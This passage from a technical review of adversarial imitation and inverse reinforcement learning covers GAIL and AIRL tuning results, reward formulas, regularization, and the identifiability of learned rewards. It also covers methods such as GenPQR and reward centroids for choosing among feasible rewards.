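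| Humanoid | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Door, demonstrations by an agent | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Door, demonstrations by people | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

It takes about 7, 13 and 69 random tries to have an even chance of reaching these percentiles. On Hopper, the extra tries improve the result very little. On Humanoid, they make the difference between a policy that is barely better than random and one that matches the expert. A comparison of two methods on Humanoid may therefore mostly reflect how much each one was tuned.

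The percentiles also depend on which hyperparameter values the researchers included in the sweep. Humanoid's 95th percentile was 0.30 in the first sweep, 0.87 in the main sweep and 0.62 in the third.

The score of 2.12 on the door task corresponds to a return of about 1,750, more than twice the 796 of the human demonstrations. The environment gives the most reward when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped before that point. A policy can therefore get a high return without copying the demonstrators closely, and its return is even weaker evidence about what they were trying to do.

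### Which settings mattered for the policy

Observation normalization, which rescales each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, often had a larger effect than the choice of optimizer or reward formula. But it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The discount factor was also among the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on every task.

Spectral normalization, which limits how steeply each layer's output can change, was the best regularizer overall. Three others were only slightly worse: gradient penalty, which penalizes unwanted slopes in the discriminator's output; dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; and weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights. On the four easiest robots, agents did very well without any regularizer.

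The need for a regularizer depended on the discriminator's learning rate. Without one, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude below the best rates for the policy. The same rate was best with two regularizers that change only the discriminator's training objective. One, PUGAIL, treats the generator's transitions as a mixture of good and bad behaviour instead of labelling them all bad. With the other regularizers, the learning rate mattered much less. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning itself acts as a regularizer.

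### One discriminator, several rewards

Another design choice is the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. In the table, D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert, and h is log D − log(1 − D).

| D | GAIL: −log(1 − D) | AIRL: h | log D | FAIRL: −h·exp(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −2.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
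| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 | −0.11 | −19.8 |

The first three formulas all rise with D, so they rank single transitions identically, but they can rank sequences differently. For example, GAIL's formula gives a higher total reward to one step at D = 0.1 and one at 0.9 than to two steps at 0.5 (2.41 against 1.39). The log D formula reverses that order (−2.41 against −1.39), and AIRL's formula gives both pairs 0. Two runs with identical discriminators but different formulas could therefore rank the same trajectories differently.

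FAIRL, a variant that minimizes a different measure of the gap between policy and expert, performed much worse than the others. Orsini and colleagues suspect the cause is its exponential term, which can make rewards extremely large.

GAIL's formula is always positive, so an agent gains by prolonging the episode, while the log D formula is always negative, so an agent gains by ending it. In tasks where better behaviour leads to longer episodes, GAIL's formula had a large advantage, apparently due more to this bias than to better imitation. Continuing each finished episode in an artificial "absorbing" state, which the discriminator also learns to score, corrects the bias. With this correction, the advantage disappeared, and AIRL's formula was the best on every task with demonstrations by trained agents.

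### Human demonstrations reverse some rankings

On the two tasks with human demonstrations, GAIL's formula did better than AIRL's. Hiding the actions from the discriminator also helped, although including them improved results on most other tasks. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularization worked better too.

The best formula may have changed because the agent could not match the human data exactly. Its episodes always lasted 200 steps, while people decided when to stop. With an ideal discriminator, GAIL's formula minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that has a fixed maximum. AIRL's formula minimizes a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the policy visits any state that the expert never visits. GAIL's bounded penalty should therefore do less harm when some mismatch is unavoidable.

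Two tasks are too few to confirm this explanation. Still, most AIRL benchmarks use artificial experts, and settings tuned on them may work poorly on human data, where researchers are more likely to want the reward itself.

### Which choices change the reward

*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) confirms that scoring by return is normal practice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the error in the estimated reward parameters as a separate measure.

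Even without measurements, it is clear that some choices change the reward's form, because they alter its formula or the functions it can represent.

| Choice | What it changes in the reward |
|---|---|
| Discriminator input | Whether the reward can depend on the state, the action or the next state |
| AIRL's policy term, π(a\|s) | Whether the discriminator's score f has to carry the expert's preferences |
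| AIRL's shaping term | Whether a separate function can absorb future value |
| Discount factor | How the shaping term weights the next state |
| Reward formula and clipping | How the discriminator's output becomes a reward |
| Absorbing state | Whether the end of an episode has a learned reward |
| Regularizer | How sharply the reward can change, or how confident the discriminator becomes |
| Observation normalization | The scale on which the network sees differences between states |

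Other settings, such as policy network size, affect the reward only by changing which transitions the generator supplies to the discriminator.

The policy term is the clearest example of how imitation and reward recovery can conflict. Including it significantly lowered scores in the first sweep, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is an off-policy optimizer, so it also learns from stored transitions of earlier policies, while AIRL's formula uses the action probabilities of the current policy. The shaping term made little difference to scores.

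Orsini and colleagues' best configuration leaves out both terms. That makes sense for imitation, and they note that the terms were meant to recover transferable rewards. But without the policy term, the discriminator, like GAIL's, retains no information about the expert's aims if training succeeds, and AIRL's formula then gives a reward of zero everywhere.

In practice, the reward wouldn't be exactly zero, because this configuration compares the expert with up to three million stored transitions. The ideal h is then the logarithm of the ratio of a transition's frequency in the expert's behaviour to its frequency in the store. The store depends on the policies the run passed through, which is another reason rewards can differ between seeds.

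The shaping term result is also weak evidence about AIRL, because it comes from the main sweep, which never used the policy term. Without that term, the discriminator's score did not have to represent the expert's advantage, and the shaping term had little future value to account for.

Orsini and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could repeat a small part of the sweep, save the rewards and compare them directly. Running several seeds per configuration would also separate the effects of the settings from those of the seed. When Kim and colleagues compared rewards directly, changing the shaping term or planning depths had about as much effect as changing the seed.

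### The shaping term in randomly generated levels

The shaping term mattered much more in a study that kept the policy term. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) used AIRL with a state-only reward in games that generate a new level for each episode. Removing the shaping term made agents do worse even on the levels that had supplied the demonstrations.

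Sestini and colleagues think that the reward could no longer generalize across levels. Another, simpler possible reason is that, with a state-only reward, f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) depends on the action only through the next state in the shaping term. Without that term, f is the same for every action in a state, so it cannot represent which action the expert prefers.

A modified version of AIRL differed from the original mainly in learning the reward on a small, fixed set of levels. Ordinary AIRL drew new levels during training, so the discriminator could tell expert from generator data by the levels alone. In a maze of connected rooms, 40 fixed levels with one demonstration each produced a reward that trained near-expert policies on new levels. Ordinary AIRL failed with 100 demonstrations and succeeded only with 1,000. With 30 fixed levels, agents did well on those levels, but the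 reward did not work on new ones.

Two further changes made training more stable and improved results on most tasks. One rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and standard deviation. The other ran three to five policy updates per discriminator update and added transitions from earlier policies to the discriminator's data. The researchers also used a reward from before the end of training, because the final one might have overfitted.

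### A better imitator can leave a worse reward

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two policy optimizers inside AIRL, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns only from recent transitions, while SAC reuses old ones and adds its own bonus for random behaviour. On four robots, with five seeds each, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance.

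The ranking reversed when the researchers used the rewards to train new policies in changed environments. They tested three pairs of mazes with different layouts and two altered versions of the Ant robot, one with disabled legs and one with longer legs. Rewards learned with PPO produced good policies in all five tests as long as SAC trained the new policies, with results close to those of SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did badly whichever optimizer trained the new policy.

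Someone who tuned AIRL by its imitation score would therefore have chosen the optimizer whose reward transferred less well. Zhang and colleagues argue at one point that a good policy ensures a good reward, which is hard to reconcile with their transfer results.

Their explanation is that SAC's entropy bonus leaks into the reward. Suppose that the expert maximizes the true state-only reward r(s) without any bonus, while SAC includes a bonus of weight α. If both arrive at the same policy π, the learned reward is

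r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)]

Here f is an arbitrary function of the state, so the middle terms are ordinary shaping. The last term depends on how random the policy is in the next state. That randomness depends on the training environment, so the reward can produce the wrong behavior in a different environment.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about the expert. If the expert also maximizes the reward plus the same entropy bonus, the last term disappears. AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus, so PPO has one too. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because SAC and PPO also differ in whether they reuse old data. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, an off-policy optimizer without an entropy bonus, which could have separated the two effects, but its gradients vanished and it imitated poorly.

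The transfer graphs show variation over five seeds in the new environment. The paper doesn't make clear whether each seed also had its own learned reward, so the graphs may show only how much policy training varies.

The researchers also trained new policies on six rewards saved late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps in the maze and between 9 and 10 million for Ant. All six worked well in both environments. The exact stopping time seems to have mattered little once the rewards had settled, although six rewards from one run are weaker evidence than rewards from six independent runs.

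### Does the reward have to be smooth?

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, claim that off-policy training fails unless the reward is smooth. A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes at most some fixed number of times as fast as its input. They encourage this by adding a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

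λE[(‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k)²]

The penalty pulls the slope of the discriminator's output towards k, and λ sets its strength.

In one set of experiments with simulated robots, agents trained without a gradient penalty earned almost no reward, except on the easiest task. Spectral normalization helped slightly, and adding randomly softened labels for the expert data helped considerably, but the agents were still far from the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to expert performance. Each result covers five seeds. The penalty mattered much less with an on-policy optimizer, and agents on Ant and HalfCheetah reached their peak sooner without the penalty.

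The proposed explanation is that off-policy methods update each estimate of long-run value using other estimates, so a narrow peak in the reward produces a peak in the estimated value, and the policy then moves toward that peak. An on-policy method that sums rewards over whole trajectories averages out more of these peaks.

Blondé and colleagues also present a theorem. If the reward's slope is at most δ, the slope of the value function should be at most

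δ / √(1 − γ²C)

where C measures how strongly the environment and the policy amplify small differences, and γ²C is below 1. This bound is too small. The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point in similar directions. A simple counterexample is a state s that never changes, with a reward of δs. Here C is 1 and the value is δs/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 its slope is 10δ, but the theorem allows only about 2.3δ. A correct use of the triangle inequality gives a larger bound under a stricter condition on amplification, so a smooth reward still implies a smooth value function in some environments.

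The claim that smoothing is necessary conflicts with the results of Orsini and colleagues, who trained excellent off-policy agents on several of the same robots without a regularizer. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also smooth the discriminator indirectly. That may explain why those methods work, but not why agents succeeded with no regularizer. A discriminator with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may change too slowly to develop sharp peaks. The gradient penalty seems to be a reliable way to stabilize off-policy training, but not the only one.

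Results for PUGAIL also differ between the two studies. It failed to reach expert-like behaviour on every robot that Blondé and colleagues tested, but beat spectral normalization on the two human tasks in the larger study. The need for a very low learning rate could explain the difference. Results for rescaling differ too. Normalizing returns did not help in Blondé and colleagues' experiments and worsened results on Hopper and Walker2d, while standardizing rewards improved Sestini and colleagues' results. However, the two groups rescaled different quantities, and one used an off-policy optimizer while the other used PPO.

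Limiting the learned reward's slope reduces the number of functions that can fit the demonstrations, which might make the rewards more similar across runs. It could also prevent the learned reward from matching abrupt changes in the true reward, such as a penalty at the edge of a cliff. The return scores in these studies cannot show whether either happened.

### Six algorithms with equal tuning

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023) tried to compare six imitation algorithms more fairly by giving each the same tuning budget. All six used SAC and the same public demonstrations for four robots. For each algorithm and each number of demonstrations (5, 10 or 25 trajectories), a search program tried 30 configurations, looking for settings that performed well even on the robot where they did worst. Arulkumaran and Lillrank then ran the best configuration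 from each search with ten seeds.

GAIL did well on every robot with every number of demonstrations. AdRIL, a simpler method that gives fixed rewards to expert transitions and fixed penalties to the agent's old ones, was much less consistent. Its return on HalfCheetah was 37 with five demonstrations, 5,957 ± 2,747 with ten and 11,244 ± 129 with 25 (± 95% confidence intervals). AdRIL is very sensitive to how many updates it makes before penalizing old behaviour.

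With five trajectories, the search selected a setting that removes the penalties, so expert transitions get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. With more demonstrations, the selected setting kept the penalties. Tuning on return therefore changed the reward formula as well as the training.

The comparison is not entirely fair, even with equal budgets. The algorithms had between 7 and 18 settings to tune, so 30 attempts explored some algorithms' settings much better than others'. GAIL also benefited from years of earlier work, including the sweeps by Orsini and colleagues, which guided the search ranges. The study also does not evaluate AIRL separately, because it treats AIRL's reward formula, policy term and shaping term as options within GAIL.

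Three of the algorithms failed almost everywhere, although earlier on-policy versions had worked in the same codebase. The failing algorithms' agents still collected more and more of the learned reward during training, so a rising learned reward did not indicate successful imitation.

### Tuning without the true reward

This is a serious problem outside benchmarks, where nobody can compute the true return. Orsini and colleagues and Arulkumaran and Lillrank used the true return to select their best settings, so their scores show what tuning can achieve when the true return is known. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Léonard Hussenot and colleagues, 2021) studies how to choose settings when the reward is unknown. Two years later, Arulkumaran and Lillrank still listed the use of substitute rewards for evaluation as an open question.

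*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) points out that a learned reward can be a poor basis for choosing between saved versions of a policy, even when it trains a good one. It suggests dividing the agent's learned reward by the expert's, so that errors in the discriminator cancel. This works only if the errors change both rewards by the same proportion. A discriminator is likely to be less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour than on the demonstrations it trained on, so the errors may not cancel when the agent behaves differently from the expert.

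Comparing learned rewards across configurations is even harder, because each reward has its own scale and may include different shaping. Dividing by the expert's reward corrects for scale, but not for an added constant or shaping.

Agreement with held-out demonstrations avoids these problems, because it compares the policy's actions with the expert's and needs no reward. But it favours configurations that imitate well, and in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues the better imitator had a reward that transferred less well. If demonstrations from a second environment are available, a better test is to train a new policy there on the frozen reward and compare its behaviour with the expert's. This requires extra training runs, preferably several per configuration.

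## How much disagreement do the demonstrations themselves allow?

Even unlimited demonstrations do not identify a single reward, because many rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well under the assumed model of the expert. All such rewards together form the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that this set is unbounded under three common models of the expert: one who always acts optimally, a maximum-entropy expert, and one whose action probabilities rise exponentially with the actions' optimal long-run values.

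Rewards consistent with the expert's policy can differ by potential shaping or in states the expert never reaches. With limited demonstrations, rewards that only roughly match the expert's true policy also remain plausible.

### One reward for every choice of state values

Suppose that an observer knows a maximum-entropy expert's policy π, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ exactly. The expert picks action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so for any two actions a and b in the same state

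Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

The policy therefore fixes the differences between action values within a state, but it does not constrain V, the value of the state itself. The observer can choose any V and set Q = V + log π. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q leaves the reward:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Each choice of V gives one reward, and all these rewards produce the same policy. The terms containing V are potential shaping. In a grid with 100 cells and four moves, the reward has 400 numbers, one for each move in each cell. The policy gives 300 independent equations, three per cell, so 100 numbers remain undetermined no matter how many demonstrations the observer collects.

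According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved for economic models of choice in 2002 that the demonstrations leave nothing else about the reward undetermined, and Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for maximum-entropy experts in 2021. Both results assume that the expert's degree of randomness is known. If it is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

Two rewards in the feasible set that differ only in V can still have a positive EPIC distance, as can two AIRL rewards that differ only in Kang's function h.

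### Places the expert never reaches

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to continuous states and actions in episodes of fixed length. The reward is then determined up to shaping and arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero. These arbitrary changes are limited for a maximum-entropy expert, because it gives every action some probability and so, with enough time, visits every state that any policy could reach from the same starting states.

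In a limited dataset, rarely visited states are as uninformative as unreachable ones. An action worth 10 units less than the best one in a given state is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen, so a few thousand decisions in that state will probably not include it.

In a small example, four rooms lie in a row, and the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring room. The door to room 4 is locked while the expert gives demonstrations. Reward R_A gives 1 per step in room 3 and nothing elsewhere. Reward R_B is the same except that it gives 2 per step in room 4. The expert can't enter room 4 while the door is locked, so both rewards produce the same expert policy in rooms 1 to 3.

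These rewards depend only on the state, so their EPIC distance depends only on where the transitions in the coverage distribution end. The table covers different shares of transitions ending in room 4, with the rest divided equally among the other rooms.

| Share ending in room 4 | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.64 |

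R_A and R_B look identical when compared only on what the demonstrations cover. When all four rooms are covered equally, they are almost as far apart as unrelated rewards (0.71). If someone unlocks the door, an agent that maximizes R_A settles in room 3 and one that maximizes R_B settles in room 4.

A third reward that pays −2 in room 4 fits the demonstrations just as well, and its distance from R_B under equal coverage is 0.90. Two runs could therefore both fit the demonstrations perfectly and still learn nearly opposite rewards by this measure. In practice they may agree much more, because a neural network extrapolates from similar states instead of picking arbitrary values. The feasible set therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance between perfect fits.

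### Why a deterministic expert leaves more open

Now suppose the door is open and the expert always acts optimally. It walks to room 3 and stays there. If the rewards of the other rooms are known, this behaviour shows only that room 4's reward is at most 1 per step, so it could be 0.9 or −1,000. A maximum-entropy expert would sometimes enter room 4, and the frequency of those visits would be enough to infer the room's reward.

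Lazzati and Metelli's definitions of the feasible sets show the same contrast. For an optimal expert, the chosen action must have the highest long-run value in each visited state, which gives one inequality for each alternative action. For a maximum-entropy expert, each alternative gives an equation instead. If the expert visits every cell of the 100-cell grid, the 300 equations reduce the reward's 400 free dimensions to 100. The 300 inequalities narrow the range of possible rewards but leave all 400 dimensions free.

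A deterministic expert also visits fewer states. Without random transitions, it repeats a single path from each starting state, so the demonstrations may never reach most of the grid. Rewards in the unvisited states can be arbitrarily low, but not arbitrarily high, because the expert would have left its path to reach a large enough reward.

When researchers fit a maximum-entropy model to such an expert, the likelihood keeps rising as the unchosen actions become less attractive, so no finite reward fits best. The result depends on when training stops or on a limit that the researcher sets. Lazzati and Metelli's estimator for maximum-entropy experts, for example, raises very small estimated probabilities to a chosen minimum, which the demonstrations do not determine. An action that never appears in a visited state gets a log-probability of −4.6 with a minimum of 0.01 and −6.9 with a minimum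 of 0.001.

### What limited data add

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives error bounds for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, so ten times as many trajectories reduce the typical error by a factor of about 3.2. No estimator can achieve a faster rate when the environment is deterministic and the expert fits the model.

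This guarantee measures errors by how strongly they affect behaviour. If one combination of weights affects the likelihood 100 times less than another, the bound allows its error to be 10 times larger. No amount of data can determine a combination that has no effect, and the same is true of shaping. So there is no sharp boundary between what limited data leave uncertain and what even unlimited data cannot determine.

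Runs can agree even when limited data makes their results wrong. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if different weights always produce different behaviour, the fitting problem has exactly one solution for a given set of demonstrations. Two runs that solved it completely would return the same slightly wrong weights. Deep networks have no such guarantee, because many different functions can fit the same finite dataset.

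### When state-only rewards help

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes most of the freedom in V, because shaping usually makes the reward depend on the action. According to the theorem Kang presents, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, there is at least one state where two actions give different expected values of the function at the next state.

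With deterministic transitions, this becomes a condition on a graph in which two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The graph must be connected, and every state must be reachable in one step from some state.

An ordinary grid can fail this test. Suppose the cells are coloured like a chessboard and the agent can move only to neighbouring cells, so every move changes colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting γ from that of every black cell then has no effect on behaviour. The learned reward could contain any multiple of this pattern, and the multiple could differ between runs. The ambiguity disappears if the agent can stay put in even one cell, because staying put doesn't change colour.

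Random transitions require a stronger condition than actions leading to different distributions of next states, because two different distributions can still give a function the same average. The expert's aims must also depend only on the state. If the expert cares about fuel or effort, no state-only reward describes its aims correctly.

### More environments and other kinds of feedback

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint, so additional correct feedback can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

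Demonstrations from experts with different discount factors can narrow down the reward. Suppose that action a ends the episode, while action b leads to a final reward w one step later. Let u be the immediate reward for a minus the immediate reward for b. An expert's action probabilities determine u − γw, where γ is the expert's discount factor, but this gives only one equation with two unknowns. If u − γw is 0.1 for an expert with γ = 0.9 and 0.5 for another with γ = 0.5, then u and w must both be 1. This calculation assumes that the two experts share the same reward and that the observer knows both discount factors.

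A second environment helps in a similar way. In the 100-cell grid, a difference between two rewards stays undetected only if it counts as shaping under both sets of transitions. The difference must then satisfy 400 equations with 200 unknowns, 100 for each environment. Usually only a constant difference does, although many others can if the two environments are very similar. Limited demonstrations weaken this benefit, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found for transfer to new dynamics.

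Comparisons can supply information that demonstrations lack. In the example with the optimal expert, learning that the expert would rather spend a step in room 3 than in room 4 adds nothing to what the expert's behaviour already showed, but asking how room 4 compares with room 1 would narrow the range further.

### Fixing the free values by convention

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, this anchor action was replacing the engine. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, the earlier formula for r becomes an equation for V:

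V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

This has exactly one bounded solution, which determines every other reward. In practice, however, many tasks have no action with a known reward, and even when one exists, the expert may rarely choose it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes the anchor method in a method called GenPQR. The user chooses weights μ(a|s) over actions and a number g(s) for each state, and requires the weighted average reward in that state to equal g(s). Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor method, and equal weights fix the average reward over all actions.

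1. A classifier estimates log π(a|s) from the demonstrations.
2. A series of regressions estimates Q(s,a), the long-run value of taking action a and then following μ, with log π − g as the reward.
3. The program computes the reward as Q(s,a) − Σμ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The paper compares GenPQR with an earlier anchor method, DeepPQR, in a simulated environment with five-dimensional states and five actions. The true reward of the anchor action is zero, as the convention assumes. Both methods start from the same policy, estimated by AIRL. The table gives averages over 100 seeds.

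| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR: correlation with truth | GenPQR: correlation with truth | DeepPQR: squared error | GenPQR: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 0.46 | 0.66 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is larger when anchor actions are scarcer. DeepPQR estimates its anchor values only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action, while GenPQR's regressions use all transitions. With 40 actions instead of five, DeepPQR's squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

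A separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories shows how much the convention matters. Using log π as the reward gave a correlation of 0.37 with the true reward, while GenPQR reached 0.72 with the same estimated policy. Apart from regression error, these two rewards differ only by shaping, so harmless shaping can greatly reduce a raw correlation. AIRL's own state-only reward had a correlation of −0.01, which is unsurprising because the true reward depends on the action.

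The correlation also depended on the policy estimate, rising from 0.72 to 0.81 when GenPQR started from a policy fitted by ordinary classification instead of AIRL. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation across seeds of roughly 0.15 with AIRL and 0.05 with classification. Each seed apparently also had its own environment and demonstrations, so these figures do not measure run-to-run spread.

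Estimating the convention from data can also work. In a test with 20 actions, the researchers used a second dataset that recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions, which let them estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 such trajectories, GenPQR's squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it used the anchor action. The error fell to 0.10 when GenPQR used the true policy and true averages, so about half of the 0.21 came from estimating the policy and the averages.

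A convention can make runs comparable even if it is wrong. Every run then estimates the same member of the feasible set, and GenPQR can compute that reward from the run's policy alone. The paper also proves that differences in value between policies are the same for every reward in the set, as long as the transitions and discount factor do not change. A correct convention matters when the reward has to work in a new environment or when someone wants to interpret its individual values.

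### Choosing one reward from the set

Without a convention or further data, most IRL methods return whichever reward in the feasible set their training happens to reach. Lazzati and Metelli propose two ways to choose the reward more deliberately.

The robust choice, from Lazzati and Metelli's paper on partial identifiability, minimizes the worst-case loss over all feasible rewards. If room 4 could be worth anything from −2 to 2, the robust estimate is 0, with a worst-case error of 2. The estimate would still be 0 if −2 and 2 were the only candidates, so it can lie outside the feasible set. When the loss is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, two runs that both fit the demonstrations perfectly can differ by at most twice the worst-case loss. If the feasible set is unbounded, however, this limit may be infinite unless the researcher first restricts the range of rewards. Lazzati and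 Metelli suggest collecting more feedback when the worst-case loss is too high for the intended use.

Lazzati and Metelli also propose using the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible set. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the best policy for this average reward also has the best average return across all the rewards in that part. The centroid depends on the bounds the researcher chooses. They prove that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 can favour some expert policies over others, so they limit the state values and advantages instead, which gives every policy equal weight.

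For a maximum-entropy expert who visits every state, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to scale and a constant. This follows from the formula for r, where the terms with V average out because the allowed state values are symmetric around zero. For a deterministic optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. The estimator gives every action in an unvisited state the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

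These formulas remove the arbitrary choice between members of the set. Two runs that estimate the same policy will return the same centroid, and in a small environment a program can compute it by counting, without training. If a deterministic expert visits 20 states, the rarest of them in 5% of episodes, about 120 sufficiently long trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

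But the centroid is a poor guide to the expert's goals. Log π had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true reward in the GenPQR experiments. Lazzati and Metelli also tested the centroids in a 10-by-10 grid with the effects of the arrow actions reversed. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions, so if the expert had pressed "right" to reach something on the right, the imitator would also press "right" and move left.

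## Is the spread ambiguity or optimization noise?

The spread is often both. Ambiguity means that several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, and the seed can determine which one a run returns. Optimization noise means that training stopped before it reached any of the best-fitting rewards.

An example from epidemiology shows ambiguity with almost no noise. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic with a standard model. They used gradient descent to fit its two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days d that a person stays infectious, to the early case counts. At first, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/d, so the early counts determine only that rate. Both β = 0.5 with d = 5 and β = 0.4 with d = 10 give growth of 0.3 per day, but one infected person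 initially infects 2.5 others in the first case and 4 in the second. In the simulation, two such fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and which one gradient descent returned depended on the starting value of d.

Longer training would not have helped. Later case counts would have, and so would clinical data on how long people stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict held-out data about equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds the condition that the models give different predictions on data unlike the training data. This definition suits IRL better because two rewards that differ only in harmless ways should count as the same reward.

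### A test for each cause

One test for ambiguity is to canonicalize the rewards from runs that fit held-out demonstrations equally well, then measure the distances between them. Distances above the noise floor point to ambiguity. Optimization noise is the more likely cause if the runs differ in fit, or if a run's reward keeps changing between checkpoints.

Fit should be measured for the reward itself. Most papers report the likelihood of the expert's actions under the generator, but the generator may not be fully optimized for the current reward, or may also be trained on other objectives. A cleaner measure is the likelihood of the demonstrations under the optimal maximum-entropy policy for the frozen reward. Outside small environments, computing that policy means training a relearner, which adds its own noise.

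Two runs can also have equally poor likelihoods and may simply make different mistakes, so their fit needs an outside benchmark. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the expert's actions, is a convenient one.

D'Amour and colleagues also check whether small differences in fit predict how well models perform on a different population. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different representatives from groups of nearly interchangeable gene variants. The models did about equally well on British test subjects but varied much more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British data would hardly have helped to find one that did well on non-British subjects.

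For IRL, the equivalent is to rank the runs by held-out likelihood and by average distance from the other runs. If the badly fitting runs are the outliers, noise is the likely cause. With five runs this check is weak, because only a perfect match between the rankings is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

### What the diagnostics can confuse

| Diagnostic | Expected from ambiguity | Expected from noise |
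|---|---|---|
| On-support and off-support distance | Small on-support, large off-support | Large on-support too |
| Convention that makes the reward unique | Distance disappears | Distance remains |
| More demonstrations | Distance falls if they add information | Little change |
| Longer training | Distance levels off above zero | Fit improves and distance shrinks |
| Exact solver in a small environment | Distance remains | Distance disappears |

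None of these results is conclusive. A large off-support distance is consistent with both ambiguity and optimization noise, because no data there determine the reward or correct noisy values. The on-support distance is more informative, but EPIC's averages include actions the expert never took, so extrapolated values still affect it.

If a distance remains under a convention such as GenPQR's, either the policies differ or the regressions added error.

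AIRL has a convention built in if the reward depends on the action and the researcher drops the shaping term. The ideal discriminator outputs the expert's share of all transitions with a given state and action. Setting this equal to AIRL's discriminator formula gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_G(s))

where ρ_E and ρ_G are the frequencies with which the expert and the generator visit the state. Only the last term depends on the generator, and it is the same for every action in a state. Subtracting each state's average reward over actions removes it. If two runs still disagree about the actions within a state, shaping cannot be the reason. Either the discriminator is badly trained or the data are too few to determine the expert's action probabilities.

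More demonstrations reduce only the ambiguity that comes from limited data. A hundred extra trajectories along the same route add no information about the rest of the map. Extra demonstrations can also increase optimization noise if the number of training steps stays fixed, because the discriminator is trained on each transition less often.

Drift in the reward during longer training is also hard to interpret. If the reward keeps changing but the fit stays the same, random minibatches may be moving the run among rewards that fit equally well. Lowering the learning rate stops the movement without improving the fit. If the rewards at late checkpoints of one run differ about as much as the rewards from separate runs, the final reward depends heavily on when training stopped.

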